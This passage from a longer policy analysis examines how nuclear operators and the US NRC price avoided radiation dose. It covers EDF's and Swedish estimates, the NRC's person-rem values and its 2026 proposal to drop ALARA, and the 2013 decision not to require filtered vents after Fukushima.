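- the ICRP had revised its risk coefficient;
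- other operators' prices offered a comparison;
- official advice on estimating a VSL had changed;
- EDF had years of experience with the old system;
- EDF had its own internal requirements for radiation protection.

The new system has one standard price, €4,500 per person-millisievert. *The evolution of the reference monetary value of the man.sievert* (2022) adds that the radiation protection manager may use €7,000 for projects with protection benefits beyond a lower collective dose. The result is meant to guide the decision without determining it.

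At a risk of 5% per sievert, €4,500 per person-millisievert comes to €90 million for each expected case avoided, about 30 times the French government's recommended VSL. Most of the €90 million is the premium for risk aversion. Engström puts the French value before the premium at about $140 per person-millisievert, adjusted to 2025 prices and average incomes in rich countries, so the premium multiplies it roughly thirtyfold. An exponent of 1.5 in the formula gives a similar multiplier, 32, for a worker at 10 mSv a year.

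EDF introduced the premium to steer money towards the most exposed workers, but its flat €4,500 price now includes the premium at every dose level. Avoiding a total of 1 person-millisievert among ten lightly exposed electricians is therefore valued the same as avoiding it for one pipefitter near the limit, unless the manager decides that the pipefitter's project qualifies for €7,000.

### Why the Swedish estimates are so much lower

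Engström recommends $57 to $171 per person-millisievert for the Swedish public and $62 to $163 for workers, in 2023 dollars. He starts from an international review of 856 survey estimates of the value of a statistical life, which gives $2.8 million to $8.3 million for Sweden. Lost production and the cost of treatment add a few per cent.

He then reduces the risk coefficient to allow for delay. His simulations put the median gap between exposure and diagnosis at 42 years for the public and 34 for workers. Economists usually count a distant harm as less costly than an immediate one, and at a discount rate of 3% a year a harm 42 years away counts for 29% of its full value. Across a range of discount rates and delays, his risk coefficient for the public falls from 5.65% per sievert to a median of 1.75%. With a VSL of $5.5 million, the price is therefore:

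$5,500,000 × 0.0175 = $96,250 per person-sievert, or about $96 per person-millisievert

Without discounting, the figure would be about $311. Some people will reject the lower number. Engström himself notes that people suffer now from the fear of a future cancer, which weakens the case for discounting the whole harm.

Discounting makes at most a threefold difference, so it can't explain why EDF's €4,500 is thirty or more times the Swedish values. The main reason is that Engström gives base values, with no premium for high individual doses. EDF's own base value, about $140, falls inside his range, so the two roughly agree on what avoiding the cancer risk is worth. EDF then pays about thirty times its base value for fairness and its own protection policy.

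Estimates also depend on who is asked. Engström and colleagues surveyed hospital staff who work with radiation for *An Estimation of the Monetary Value of the Person-Sievert* (2024). They asked what staff would pay to reduce radon in their homes, and what lump sum they would accept to work with an X-ray machine that exposed them to more radiation. The 718 respondents gave a median VSL of $50 million, from which the team derived an alpha of $1,600, more than ten times the middle of Engström's range for workers.

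That result is fragile. Only 15% of the staff replied, and for the same change in risk, the sum they demanded was typically ten times what they would pay. On one of the radon questions, the team excluded 316 of 622 answers in its sensitivity analysis because the respondents were not confident they would pay the amount they had named. Engström prefers the lower range because it lets radiation protection compete for public money on the same terms as road safety or medical care.

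The price chosen can change whether protective equipment is judged worth buying. At Skaraborg Hospital in Sweden, Engström calculated that a set of real-time dosimeters cost $800 per person-millisievert avoided, and that a better overhead X-ray shield would cost $1,900. Both exceeded the $450 upper limit he was using at the time, but they would fall well below EDF's price.

Engström's comparison of four international surveys suggests that nuclear utilities have moved further from his figures over time. In 2025 dollars, their prices ranged from $200 to $540 in the 1998 survey and from $890 to $10,000 in the one published in 2018. The mix of respondents changed between surveys, but that alone can't explain such a large rise.

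### Operators that refuse to set a price

Engie Electrabel in Belgium, the Loviisa plant in Finland, Sizewell B in Britain and nine of Japan's ten utilities had no set price for avoiding a unit of dose. South Korea's nuclear operator had none either but was considering one. All of them said they still kept doses as low as reasonably achievable.

Several Japanese utilities said that a price played no part in their decisions. Other operators said that their regulators had not asked for one, or that a single criterion was too simple for projects that differ so much. The British operator said that it could judge its efforts against good industry practice, and that having no price gave it more flexibility.

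Eight American plants had used a price for avoided dose but dropped it on the advice of their legal departments. A likely worry is that a worker with cancer could show a court the plant's calculation that preventing the dose was too expensive.

Operators that use a price defend it by saying it makes them document their decisions. To run the calculation, the radiation protection staff have to ask maintenance, planning and other departments what a project would involve, and then record the decision and the reasons for it. They can show that record to the regulator and the workforce, though the American lawyers may have seen it as a liability.

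The critics are right that one price can't rank every project, as the utilities' own practice shows. Krško added a second price for jobs with a high collective dose, and many operators approve projects that cost more per unit of dose avoided than their price. Tokyo Electric, the only Japanese company with a price, uses it only at Fukushima, where it has had to rank a great many hazardous jobs against each other since 2015. It chose five prices, the highest 200 times the lowest. With more prices, though, staff have to predict each worker's dose before they know which price applies.

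The users' defence is also weaker than it sounds, because few respondents had documents explaining how they had arrived at their price or how staff should apply it. A plant's staff may therefore carefully record that a project cost less than €1,200 per person-millisievert without being able to explain why the figure is €1,200.

Even so, an operator with a poorly explained price is easier to question than one with no price. In the Czech Republic, the decree requires an operator that uses its own price to justify it, so the regulator does not have to ask.

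## The US price of a person-rem, from 1975 to the 2026 proposal to drop ALARA

Most national regulators let plant operators set the price of avoided dose. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had its own price since 1975, currently $5,200 per person-rem, and uses it to judge whether a safety measure is worth requiring. In July 2026 the NRC proposed removing ALARA from its regulations, and in the same document offered the $5,200 figure as a test of when further protection costs too much.

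### The interim $1,000

The question of a price came up in 1974, at a hearing on the small amounts of radioactive material that reactors release in normal operation. The Commission wanted to weigh the cost of treating those releases against the dose to people living nearby, so it needed a dollar value for a person-rem. Values in the studies on record ranged from $10 to $980. The Commission found no consensus and no adequate basis for picking a number, and it observed that the choice involved "aesthetic, moral, and human values" that are hard to quantify. In 1975 it still adopted $1,000 as an interim measure. The NRC recounts this history in *Reassessment of NRC's Dollar Per Person-Rem Conversion Factor Policy* (NUREG-1530, 2022).

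The $1,000 figure was a round number slightly above the highest published estimate, and the Commission did not derive it from a value of life and a risk coefficient. Under the rule, once a plant's releases give nobody more than 3 millirem a year from liquids and 5 millirem a year from gases, the operator need not add treatment equipment that costs more than $1,000 for each person-rem avoided among people within 50 miles. For example, a system that costs $80,000 and avoids 50 person-rem each year costs $1,600 per person-rem, so the operator can leave it out.

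The Commission set the same price, $1,000, for a rem to the thyroid alone as for a rem to the whole body. Two years later the ICRP gave the thyroid a weight of 0.03 in its whole-body total. By that measure, the rule's price for avoiding a given risk was about 33 times as high for a thyroid dose as for a whole-body dose.

The interim figure soon spread beyond routine releases. In 1977 NRC staff recommended it for judging new safety requirements in general, and from 1982 they used it to rank unresolved safety problems. A 1985 analysis for General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor applied it to 80 possible design changes. In 1983 the Commission included the figure, with a provision for inflation, in a trial policy on severe accidents and asked for comments. Some respondents wanted a price as low as $100. Others thought $1,000 was too low but offered no alternative. The Commission dropped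 the figure from the final policy in 1986.

The $1,000 originally covered only health effects. In October 1985 the staff redefined it to cover all losses outside the plant, including property damage, without changing the amount. But dose is a poor proxy for property damage. Evacuating a town after an accident lowers the residents' collective dose but adds the cost of abandoned homes and businesses. An analyst using a single price per person-rem for all losses would count the lower dose as a benefit and leave out that cost.

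### The sums behind $2,000 and $5,200

In 1995 the NRC replaced the interim figure with the product of a value of a statistical life and a risk per rem. For the first term it took $3 million, the middle of the estimates from many willingness-to-pay studies. For the second it took the ICRP's 1990 figure for the general population, 7.3 in 10,000 per rem:

$3,000,000 × 0.00073 = $2,190, rounded to $2,000

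The 2022 edition of NUREG-1530 keeps the method and updates both numbers. The NRC did no new research on the value of a statistical life. It averaged the figures that two other agencies used, $9.3 million at the Department of Transportation and $8.7 million at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), to get $9.0 million in 2014 dollars. The risk figure also came from the EPA:

$9,000,000 × 0.00058 = $5,220, rounded to $5,200

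The value of a statistical life had tripled and the risk per rem had fallen by about a fifth. Rounding accounts for the rest of the change, because the NRC rounded the 1995 result to the nearest thousand dollars and now rounds to two significant figures.

The table converts each price to 2014 dollars with the US consumer price index.

| Year | Price per person-rem | In 2014 dollars | What the price covered |
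|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $1,000 | $4,400 | Health effects |
| 1985 | $1,000 | $2,200 | Health effects and property damage |
| 1995 | $2,000 | $3,100 | Fatal and nonfatal cancers, severe hereditary effects |
| 2022 | $5,200 | $5,200 | Fatal cancers |

The price doubled between 1975 and 1995, but after inflation it fell by about 30%. The 2022 price, also after inflation, is only about 18% above the interim figure that the Commission chose in 1975 without a calculation. This is partly because the NRC didn't adjust the $2,000 price for inflation for two decades. A formula now raises the price each year with consumer prices and, more slowly, with earnings.

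Each revision reduced the harms that the price covered. In 1995 the NRC removed property damage, which analysts now have to estimate separately. In 2022 it removed nonfatal cancers and hereditary effects. It reasoned that the value of a statistical life covers only death, so analysts should multiply it only by the risk of death. This is more consistent, but $5,200 no longer represents the whole harm from a person-rem. NRC staff were writing separate guidance on nonfatal cancers, and an analyst who leaves out these cancers will undervalue protection.

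A price of $5,200 per person-rem is $520 per person-millisievert, or $520,000 per person-sievert. That is less than half the median price among the utilities in the 2017 survey. NUREG-1530 explains much of the gap. A plant that reduces workers' doses also saves scarce labour, because a specialist welder who has used up the year's dose allowance has to stop working in radiation areas. In 2022 the NRC called such savings "valid utility considerations" and expected operators to keep using higher prices than its own.

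### Uncertainty, discounting and limits on the price

For sensitivity tests, the NRC gives a low price of $2,600 and a high price of $7,800, 50% below and above the main figure. The staff justified the range by varying one input at a time. A risk coefficient of 2.9 in 10,000 would give the low price, and 8.7 in 10,000 would give the high one. The EPA's 90% confidence interval for the coefficient is slightly wider, from 2.8 to 10 in 10,000.

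The range is much wider if both inputs are wrong in the same direction. The Department of Transportation's low and high values of a statistical life are about $5.3 million and $13.2 million. Combining these with the two ends of the EPA interval gives prices from about $1,500 to $13,200, a ninefold spread, compared with threefold for the NRC's own range.

Discounting can matter as much as the price of a person-rem. At $5,200 per person-rem, a shield that avoids 10 person-rem a year for 20 years has a benefit of $52,000 a year, or $1.04 million in total. NRC analysts discount future benefits to their present value, which is about $774,000 at 3% a year and $551,000 at 7%. If the shield costs $650,000, it is worth buying at 3% but not at 7%.

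This discounting covers the years between the decision and the dose. The price includes no reduction for the decades that usually pass between a dose and a cancer. Engström made that adjustment for Sweden. Discounting at 3% a year over a 42-year delay would cut the $5,200 price to about $1,500.

The NRC allows analysts to use the price only for small risks spread over a population, not for doses high enough to damage tissue or cause early death. The price also has no role in the agency's basic legal duty to ensure adequate protection of the public, for which it can order whatever it considers necessary. To require more of an existing plant, the agency generally has to show that the change would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost. In that comparison, it values the avoided dose at the NRC price, as it did when it considered filters for reactor vents after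 the Fukushima accident.

The price is only one input to the NRC's decisions. When it rose from $2,000 to $5,200 per person-rem, the NRC chose not to reopen past decisions, explaining that when costs and benefits are close, for example within a factor of five, it relies more on other considerations. The price had risen by a factor of 2.6, so by that standard the increase would seldom have determined the outcome. A price with so wide a margin around it would give little help to an operator looking for a clear point at which to stop reducing doses.

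### Executive Order 14300

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations to support a fourfold increase in American nuclear capacity by 2050. Section 5(b) required the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model (LNT) and ALARA, and to consider "determinate radiation limits", meaning fixed limits that would leave operators with little more to do once they had met them.

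The Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA by the time McDermott (2026) of the Associated Press reported on the NRC's plan, in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*. The NRC released its proposal, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, on 1 July 2026.

The NRC's proposal removes ALARA but keeps the linear model and the main dose limits. The NRC accepted that cells repair some radiation damage and that risk estimates at very low doses are uncertain, but it found no alternative model that scientists agree on and regulators could use. It also rejected a system built only on fixed limits, because that would need a dose below which cancer risk is zero. According to a 2020 analysis that the NRC cites, any such threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, while the annual limit for workers is 5 rem.

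### The NRC's case, in 2021 and in 2026

Five years earlier, in August 2021, the NRC had defended ALARA when it rejected three petitions received in 2015. The petitions asked it to abandon LNT, double the worker limit to 10 rem and allow the public the same dose as workers. The petitioners argued that low doses are beneficial, which would make ALARA pointless. The NRC found no compelling evidence of a benefit that could support a regulation. Some commenters had also complained that ALARA was expensive and held back the industry. The NRC answered that compliance depends on whether an operator has taken reasonable steps to track and reduce doses, and does not require the lowest possible dose or the use of every available method.

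In the 2026 proposal, the NRC says that this description is still correct, but argues that in practice people came over time to expect any available means of reducing dose to be used, however small the gain. ALARA gives no clear point at which a dose is low enough, which exposes operators to inconsistent enforcement. The NRC adds that this caution may do more harm than the radiation if it discourages the use of nuclear power.

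As evidence, the NRC notes that American operators vary widely in what they will pay to avoid a person-rem, and that most pay well above its own price. This is weak support, because in 2022 the NRC attributed those higher prices to the cost of labour and told operators to expect to keep using them. An operator that pays $15,000 to avoid a person-rem may be too cautious, or it may be saving $10,000 in wages.

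The NRC's better argument is that its rule contains no price, so two inspectors can reach different conclusions about the same plant and neither can show that the other is wrong. That is a good reason to publish a number, but less clearly a reason to delete the ALARA duty, because the number could define what "reasonable" means. The NRC considered clarifying ALARA and decided that this would not solve the problem for good. Yet it also writes that it could have accepted the proposed conclusions under the existing rule if operators had reached them by themselves.

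### $5,200 as a test of reasonable cost

The price appears in the proposal's explanation of the "graded approach to dose management" that would replace ALARA. The NRC plans to issue guidance under which an operator may compare the cost of a protective measure with a reasonable price for the dose it avoids, such as the $5,200 per person-rem in NUREG-1530. If the measure costs more than that price, the operator has an acceptable reason not to adopt it, provided that doses stay within the legal limits. The NRC describes the change as "replacing the subjectivity of the current ALARA-based regulations with objective cost-benefit analyses".

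Suppose 20 workers would each receive 1 rem during a repair, a collective dose of 20 person-rem. Temporary shielding would halve the dose for $60,000, or $6,000 per person-rem avoided, so the operator could decline it. A remote-controlled tool with the same effect would cost $40,000, or $4,000 per person-rem avoided, and would pass the test. Électricité de France would buy either one, because it uses a value of €4,500 per person-millisievert, equivalent to €45,000 per person-rem.

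The $5,200 figure is in 2014 dollars, and consumer prices have risen by more than a third since then. The equivalent today is at least $7,000, which is high enough to justify the shielding. An operator who used $5,200 without adjusting for inflation would reject protection that the NRC's method supports.

The price would bind operators less than the prices in the Czech decree do. The NRC plans to put it in guidance issued after the rule, as one acceptable method, and operators could propose others. The passage is clearer about when an operator may refuse a measure than about whether it must adopt one that costs less than $5,200 per person-rem.

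### Thresholds below the limits

The graded approach ties certain duties to certain doses. For workers, the NRC gives these examples:

| Expected dose in a year | What the operator has to do or may do |
|---|---|
| Above 100 millirem | Give workers radiation safety instruction |
| Above 500 millirem | Monitor each worker's dose |
| Above 5 rem (the limit) | Use one of the special procedures for exceeding the limit |

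The first two duties already exist in the regulations. Neither requires the operator to reduce a dose, and the table has no step between 500 millirem and 5 rem, a tenfold range. The NRC expects later guidance to add thresholds and measures such as shielding and extra planning.

The purpose of reducing doses also changes. According to the NRC, reducing the public's dose below the limit is not in itself necessary for protecting health, and serves to keep a safe margin from the limit. This is hard to reconcile with the price of $5,200 per person-rem, which rests on the linear model. Spending that much to avoid a person-rem below the limit is justified only if it does harm, in which case avoiding it protects health.

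For doses to the public, the NRC would accept skipping the cost-benefit test when the projected dose is under 25 millirem a year, a quarter of the limit. Above that level, the operator could apply the value of $5,200 per person-rem. A facility that gave 10,000 neighbours 20 millirem each per year would need no analysis, although their collective dose would be 200 person-rem, worth $1.04 million a year at the NRC price. A facility that gave 100 people 30 millirem each would need an analysis for 3 person-rem, worth $15,600.

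The first case is unlikely in practice. Operators calculate public dose for an imaginary person who lives close by and eats local food, and nearly everybody else receives far less. EPA studies of 412 facilities found that air emissions from most gave less than 1 millirem a year, and none exceeded 10. The NRC nevertheless proposes to raise its standard for air emissions from 10 to 25 millirem. An operator above 25 would have to consider corrective action, and could again use the NUREG-1530 price to show that the action was not worth its cost. It could then propose a higher figure for itself, provided it stayed below the public limit.

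### Going above the limits

NRC chairman Ho Nieh told reporters that the standards for workers and the public "are not changing", as McDermott reports. This is true of the standard annual limits, but the proposal makes it easier to exceed them. Under a new "planned occupational dose limit extension", a worker could use up dose allowance left over from earlier years:

available dose = (5 years × 5 rem) − dose received in this year and the previous four

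A worker who had received 1 rem in each of the past four years and nothing yet this year would have 21 rem available, but a second cap, twice the annual limit, would hold the total for the year to 10 rem. At 5% per sievert, 10 rem adds about 1 in 200 to the worker's risk. The ICRP's limit allows the same dose over five years.

The operator would have to approve the extension in writing beforehand and tell the worker about the expected dose and its risks. Minors and women who have declared a pregnancy could not take part. The NRC argues that annual limits are yearly shares of an acceptable lifetime dose, so a high year after several low ones does not raise the total above what the limits already allow. That follows from the linear model, in which risk depends only on the total dose. The existing rules contain a similar procedure with more paperwork, and no operator has used it since its introduction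 in 1991.

Operators could also ask for a higher public dose limit at particular sites. The current regulations cap such requests at 500 millirem a year. The NRC would remove the cap and judge each request individually, and it expects to approve higher limits outside a facility's boundary only for short periods or small populations.

### Savings and objections

The NRC estimates that the proposal would save the industry about $9.5 million a year, state regulators $244,000 and itself $704,000, for a total of about $10.5 million a year at a discount rate of 7%. Even if all the industry's savings went to the country's 90 or so power reactors, each would save only about $100,000 a year. Nieh does not expect major changes at existing plants, according to McDermott. He expects the main gain to go to companies that design small reactors, which could move faster if they knew in advance how much protection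 the NRC would accept.

At the NRC's price of $5,200 per person-rem, the added harm would outweigh the estimated savings of $10.5 million a year if the change raised the collective dose of all American workers and neighbours by more than about 2,000 person-rem a year. A dose of that size corresponds to a little over one expected cancer death. With the price updated for inflation, the break-even point falls to about 1,500 person-rem. The NRC's summary of its economic analysis lists the savings but gives no estimate of any rise in dose.

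The main dispute is whether doses would rise without ALARA. An NRC press release describes the dose limits as well below the levels associated with known health effects, and the agency concluded that keeping ALARA adds cost without a measurable safety benefit. However, nobody could detect one extra cancer death a year, so a benefit of that size would not be measurable.

American workers rarely come near the dose limits, and the NRC attributes this to dose management that operators have generally based on ALARA. That explanation also gives critics of the proposal an argument, because low doses under ALARA are not good evidence that doses would stay low without it.

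Existing operators may hold doses down, at least at first, by keeping their current programmes, as Nuclear News noted. Large plants also have a financial reason to limit doses, because lower doses keep skilled workers available. The proposed extension would weaken that incentive, since a welder who reached 5 rem in spring could continue working. New companies would have no ALARA programme to keep.

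Objections in Congress have been as much about the process as about radiation. In a letter of 18 September, posted by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers told Nieh they were particularly concerned about the radiation proposal, including the dose extension and the higher public limits. They supported an efficient regulator, but asked whether the NRC had examined the combined effect of 27 rulemakings under the executive order. They also wanted the justification for each change and the internal objections staff had filed.

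The NRC formally published the proposal on 15 July, with comments due by 31 August, according to the National Law Review (2026). Senator Patty Murray asked for more time, but Nieh (2026) refused in a letter of 21 August, saying that 45 days was enough. The NRC told reporters in July that it expected to finish the rule "in the coming months".

The NRC had apparently not completed the radiation rule by late October. On 22 October it completed a different rule, which lets companies use test data from government reactor projects in licence applications. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data* (2026) describes that rule as the first major change to reactor regulations to become final under Executive Order 14300. Until the NRC completes the radiation rule, ALARA remains a legal requirement for its licensees, and the only price for dose in the regulations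 themselves is the interim $1,000 from 1975.

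## Filters for reactor vents after Fukushima

The NRC first adopted its price per person-rem for routine releases, which plants can measure every year. After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, its staff applied the price to a much rarer event, a reactor meltdown followed by a large release of radioactive material. They wanted to know whether the owners of 31 American reactors should have to fit filters to their emergency vents. The staff estimated that the filters would cost about twelve times as much as they were worth, but recommended them anyway. In March 2013 the commissioners declined to order them.

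### What the vents and filters do

A reactor's containment is the sealed structure meant to hold radioactive material in if the fuel melts. A vent is a pipe from the containment to the plant's exhaust stack, according to Power Magazine. Operators open it when steam and gas could burst the containment.

The Fukushima reactors that melted down were boiling water reactors with a small containment called Mark I. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *More Pressure Venting Improvements to Be Required for Some Nuclear Plants* (2013), a Mark I containment is one-eighth the size of the containment at a pressurised water reactor, the other common type, and the later Mark II is one-sixth the size. A boiling water reactor also has about three times as much zirconium in its core, and hot zirconium reacts with steam to produce hydrogen. Pressure therefore rises quickly in an accident. An older NRC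 study of one Mark I plant estimated a roughly 75% chance that its containment would fail after a core melt.

At Fukushima the operators could not get the vents to work. High pressure hampered their attempts to cool the cores, and hydrogen escaped into the reactor buildings and exploded. Three of the site's six units suffered core damage. The United States had 23 reactors with Mark I containments and eight with Mark II, at 20 sites. In March 2012 the NRC ordered their owners to install reliable vents. It acted under its basic duty to ensure adequate protection, so it did not have to compare costs with benefits.

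The 2012 order was meant to prevent core damage and did not require the vents to keep working after it. Once fuel has melted, opening a vent releases radioactive gas. Normally the gas first bubbles through a large pool of water inside the containment, which traps some of the radioactive material, but nobody can predict how much. Operators may also have to vent from a part of the containment where the gas bypasses the pool. A filter on the vent pipe would catch most of the radioactive material whichever route the gas took.

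In November 2012 the staff gave the commissioners four options. They could leave the 2012 order as it was, require vents that still worked after a meltdown (about $2 million per reactor), or require such vents with filters (about $15 million). They could also set a standard for how much radioactive material a plant must hold back and let each owner choose how to meet it.

### The value of a filter at one reactor

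The NRC staff's *Evaluation of Options* estimated the chance of a core-damaging accident in which better vents would help at 2 in 100,000 per reactor per year. Without further measures, the average dose to people within 50 miles would be 10.2 person-rem per reactor per year, weighting each possible accident by its probability. A filter would reduce this to 2.0, avoiding 8.2 person-rem a year.

Dividing 8.2 by the probability gives the dose the filter would avoid if the accident happened, about 410,000 person-rem. At 5% per sievert that is roughly 200 cases of cancer or heritable harm. The staff used the NRC's price at the time, $2,000 per person-rem, and assumed that a reactor would run for another 25 years:

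410,000 person-rem × $2,000 = $820 million if the accident happens

$820 million × 0.00002 = $16,400 a year

$16,400 × 17.6 = about $290,000 over the reactor's remaining life

The last multiplier is the present value of $1 a year for 25 years at a discount rate of 3%. A harm valued at $820 million therefore justifies spending only $290,000.

People receive almost all of this dose after returning to contaminated land, because the simulations assume that those near the plant evacuate during the first days of the accident. The staff assumed that residents would go home once the projected dose fell below a threshold such as 500 millirem a year. A stricter threshold would reduce the person-rem but increase the property losses.

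The staff counted property separately, as the NRC has done since 1995. The table shows their estimates for one reactor.

| Item | Vent that works after a meltdown | Vent with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Dose to the public avoided | $150,000 | $290,000 |
| Dose to workers avoided | $11,000 | $19,000 |
| Damage to property off the site avoided | $348,000 | $600,000 |
| Damage to the plant and its neighbours on the site avoided | $268,000 | $430,000 |
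| Total benefit | $777,000 | $1,339,000 |
| Cost to the owner and the NRC | $2,027,000 | $16,127,000 |
| Shortfall | $1,250,000 | $14,788,000 |

Each dollar spent on the simpler vent returned 38 cents of benefit, compared with eight cents for the filtered one. Some people the staff consulted thought a filter would really cost $30 million to $45 million, which would make the shortfall larger.

### The sensitivity tests

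The NRC was then considering a higher price of $4,000 per person-rem. The staff tested that price and also an accident frequency ten times as high, roughly the upper end of their uncertainty range.

| Assumptions | Benefit of a filter | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 a year, $2,000 per person-rem | $1.3 million | −$14.8 million |
| 1 in 50,000 a year, $4,000 per person-rem | $1.6 million | −$14.5 million |
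| 1 in 5,000 a year, $2,000 per person-rem | $13.4 million | −$2.7 million |
| 1 in 5,000 a year, $4,000 per person-rem | $16.5 million | +$0.4 million |

Doubling the price of a person-rem barely changed the result, because avoided dose made up less than a quarter of the benefit. If only that price changed, it would have to reach about $98,000, roughly 19 times the NRC's current $5,200, for the filter's benefits to cover its cost. Accident frequency matters far more, since it multiplies every benefit in the table.

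The size of the release matters about as much. In one pessimistic simulation, the pool and the sprays inside the containment trapped very little radioactive material, so the public dose avoided rose to nearly 4 million person-rem and the economic loss to $33 billion. Avoiding that loss was worth $11.6 million per reactor at the original frequency, before counting any health effects. Adding the avoided dose and the damage on the site brings the benefit to about $14.9 million, close to the cost of a filter.

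The staff also estimated costs and benefits for all 31 reactors together in the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis and Backfitting for the Consideration of Additional Requirements*. Filters would cost $520 million to $670 million and bring benefits of about $52 million. The estimated benefits ranged from $0.7 million under the most optimistic assumptions about accidents to $230 million under the most pessimistic. Even the highest benefit was less than half the lowest cost.

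### Why the staff recommended filters anyway

The staff acknowledged that the quantified benefits did not cover the costs. NRC guidance allowed them to consider factors they could not express in money, and they listed eleven. The most important was defence in depth, the principle that a plant should have several barriers against a release so that safety never depends on just one. The NRC had long accepted weak containment for these reactors because it thought core damage unlikely. At Fukushima, the same loss of power disabled both the cooling and the vents, so the barriers failed together.

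Several other factors concerned how an accident would unfold. The model assumed that only one reactor would melt down at a time. The frequency of earthquakes and floods, which can damage several reactors at once, was hard to estimate. Operators might also open a filtered vent sooner, because they would worry less about what came out of it. Venting sooner would remove hydrogen and help them cool the core.

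The staff also pointed to foreign practice. According to NRC briefing slides, 13 of the 44 boiling water reactors outside the United States already had filtered vents, the owners of 25 had committed to installing them, and only four had no plans to.

The staff ranked the options from lowest to highest on each factor but did not estimate what any factor was worth. In the fleet analysis, they combined all the unquantified benefits into one term, B_Q. They calculated that, in the least favourable comparison, filters would be worthwhile if B_Q was at least $630 million. They concluded that B_Q was large enough, based on the "assignment of a high value to each of the qualitative benefits".

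### The commissioners' decision

The commissioners questioned the staff about the recommendation at a public briefing in January 2013. According to an NRC record of their follow-up requests, they asked how the fourth option, a standard that owners could meet in their own way, would address fewer accident scenarios than filters would. They also asked for the staff's view of an industry analysis of ways to limit releases. The agency's independent advisory committee on reactor safety preferred the fourth option. In reply, the staff agreed with the committee that defence in depth was the main consideration for reactors with weak containments.

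The industry also wanted a performance standard. It argued that plants could use the sprays and pools they already had, and the staff's simulations gave this some support. With no water sprayed on the core and no vent, 1.3% of the reactor's caesium escaped within 48 hours. Spraying water reduced that to 0.38%, and using a vent as well reduced it only to 0.34%.

On 19 March 2013 the commissioners approved the second option, vents that keep working after a meltdown, and did not order filters. A majority voted to disregard the staff's recommendation, according to *NRC Commissioners vote down their staff recommendation for filtered vent* (2013), a press release from the campaign group Beyond Nuclear. According to an NRC press release, the agency would order better vents immediately and separately work on a rule about cooling melted fuel and retaining radioactive material.

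Commissioner Kristine Svinicki had explained her doubts about filters a year earlier. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *To Filter or Not to Filter, That is the Question* summarises her view that so many things would have to go wrong before a filter was needed that the need would never arise at an American reactor. The group replied that the same things would have to go wrong before anyone used the vents, which she had voted to require.

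That reply was weak in 2012 because, unlike a filter, the vents ordered that year could help prevent core damage. It was much stronger against the 2013 decision, because the improvements the commissioners ordered then are, like a filter, useful only after a meltdown.

Those improvements had also failed the cost test, by $1.25 million per reactor. If the commissioners accepted the staff's figures, they must have thought the unquantified benefits of the better vents were worth at least that much. A filter would have added another $13.5 million to the shortfall, and they did not think its additional unquantified benefits were worth that. Both the staff and the commissioners relied on qualitative factors but disagreed about how much those factors were worth.

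ENR's *NRC Moves on a Post-Fukushima Recommendation* reports that the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, praised the decision to postpone action on filters, but Senator Barbara Boxer said the NRC should follow its safety experts.

The commissioners gave the staff a year for a technical evaluation and set a March 2017 deadline for a final rule. Satorius, the agency's executive director for operations, later sent them a draft basis for the rule in *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction*. In August 2015 the commissioners voted three to one not to seek public comment on filters, with Commissioner Jeff Baran dissenting. In a statement (Three Mile Island Alert, *Markey*, 2015), Senator Edward Markey called the vote one of a series of safety failures since Fukushima. The NRC never required the filters.

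### Did the qualitative factors justify the filters?

The case for the staff is that their model left out things that clearly matter. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, but the model allowed for only one meltdown. Reactors elsewhere in Japan also shut down after the accident. When the staff assumed a similar shutdown of all 31 of the American reactors in question, the replacement electricity costs that filters might avoid rose from $10 million to $28 million. They considered this scenario too speculative for the main estimate. They also had no defensible way to value contaminated parks or wildlife. If the NRC had counted only what it could price, it would in effect have valued all of these at zero.

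But to close the gap, the unquantified benefits had to be worth about eleven times the quantified ones. Allowing for a second meltdown at the same site might double the benefit, and a realistic allowance for earthquakes and floods might raise it several times more. Together these could close much of the gap, but the staff did not show that they would.

Some of the factors also overlapped. Defence in depth, independence of barriers and emergency planning all covered the benefit of reducing harm from a containment that was likely to fail, and the calculation had already included much of that harm. Foreign practice was evidence that other regulators had judged filters worthwhile, but it was not a further benefit.

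The staff treated uncertainty as a reason to act, but the true frequency could be below 1 in 50,000 as well as above it, and their tables did not include a lower figure. Uncertainty strengthens the case for acting only if the best estimate was too low or if society will pay extra to avoid a disaster. Paying extra is a respectable reason, but it is a value judgment that the commissioners could have made openly, as EDF did when it added a premium for high individual doses.

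The staff broke no rule, because the Commission had said in 1993 that its test was flexible enough for qualitative arguments. But a test that sets no limit on the weight of those arguments can approve almost anything, and reactor owners cannot predict what the NRC will require. Even a rough, wide range for each factor would have let the commissioners see which factors had to be large for the benefits of filters to exceed their cost.

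### Pricing an accident that has hardly ever happened

The staff estimated the frequency of a meltdown from plant risk models and engineering judgement, and experience can barely test the estimate. The 31 reactors had about 775 years of operation left between them. If the frequency is 1 in 50,000 per reactor per year, the chance of no accident in that time is about 98%. If it is 1 in 5,000, the chance is still about 86%. Decades without an accident would do little to show which figure was right, although the choice between them changes the value of a filter by $12 million. Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are also hard to test, and there are no past accidents to count.

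Counting actual accidents gives a much higher frequency. About 50 reactors worldwide had Mark I or Mark II containments. If each had run for roughly 30 years by 2011, Fukushima was one accident in 1,500 reactor-years, more than 30 times the staff's frequency. At that rate, a filter would be worth more than twice its cost. But one accident is very weak evidence, and the tsunami risk on that coast is a poor guide to the risk at an inland American plant.

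Expected value also treats a certain loss of $16,400 a year as equivalent to a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of losing $820 million. An owner of thousands of reactors might reasonably be indifferent between the two, but a town next to one reactor probably would not be. The $2,000 price included no premium for that difference.

The staff's break-even chart avoided some of these problems by showing how much harm a filter would have to prevent per accident to justify its cost. At the staff's estimated accident frequency, a $15 million filter would have to prevent about $46 billion of harm, compared with their best estimate of $3.8 billion. A $45 million filter would have to prevent about $130 billion. For comparison, the staff cited damage estimates of about $45 billion for Hurricane Andrew and $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina. With the staff's estimate of $3.8 billion, the $15 million filter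 would break even if the accident were about twelve times as likely, or roughly 1 in 4,200 a year.

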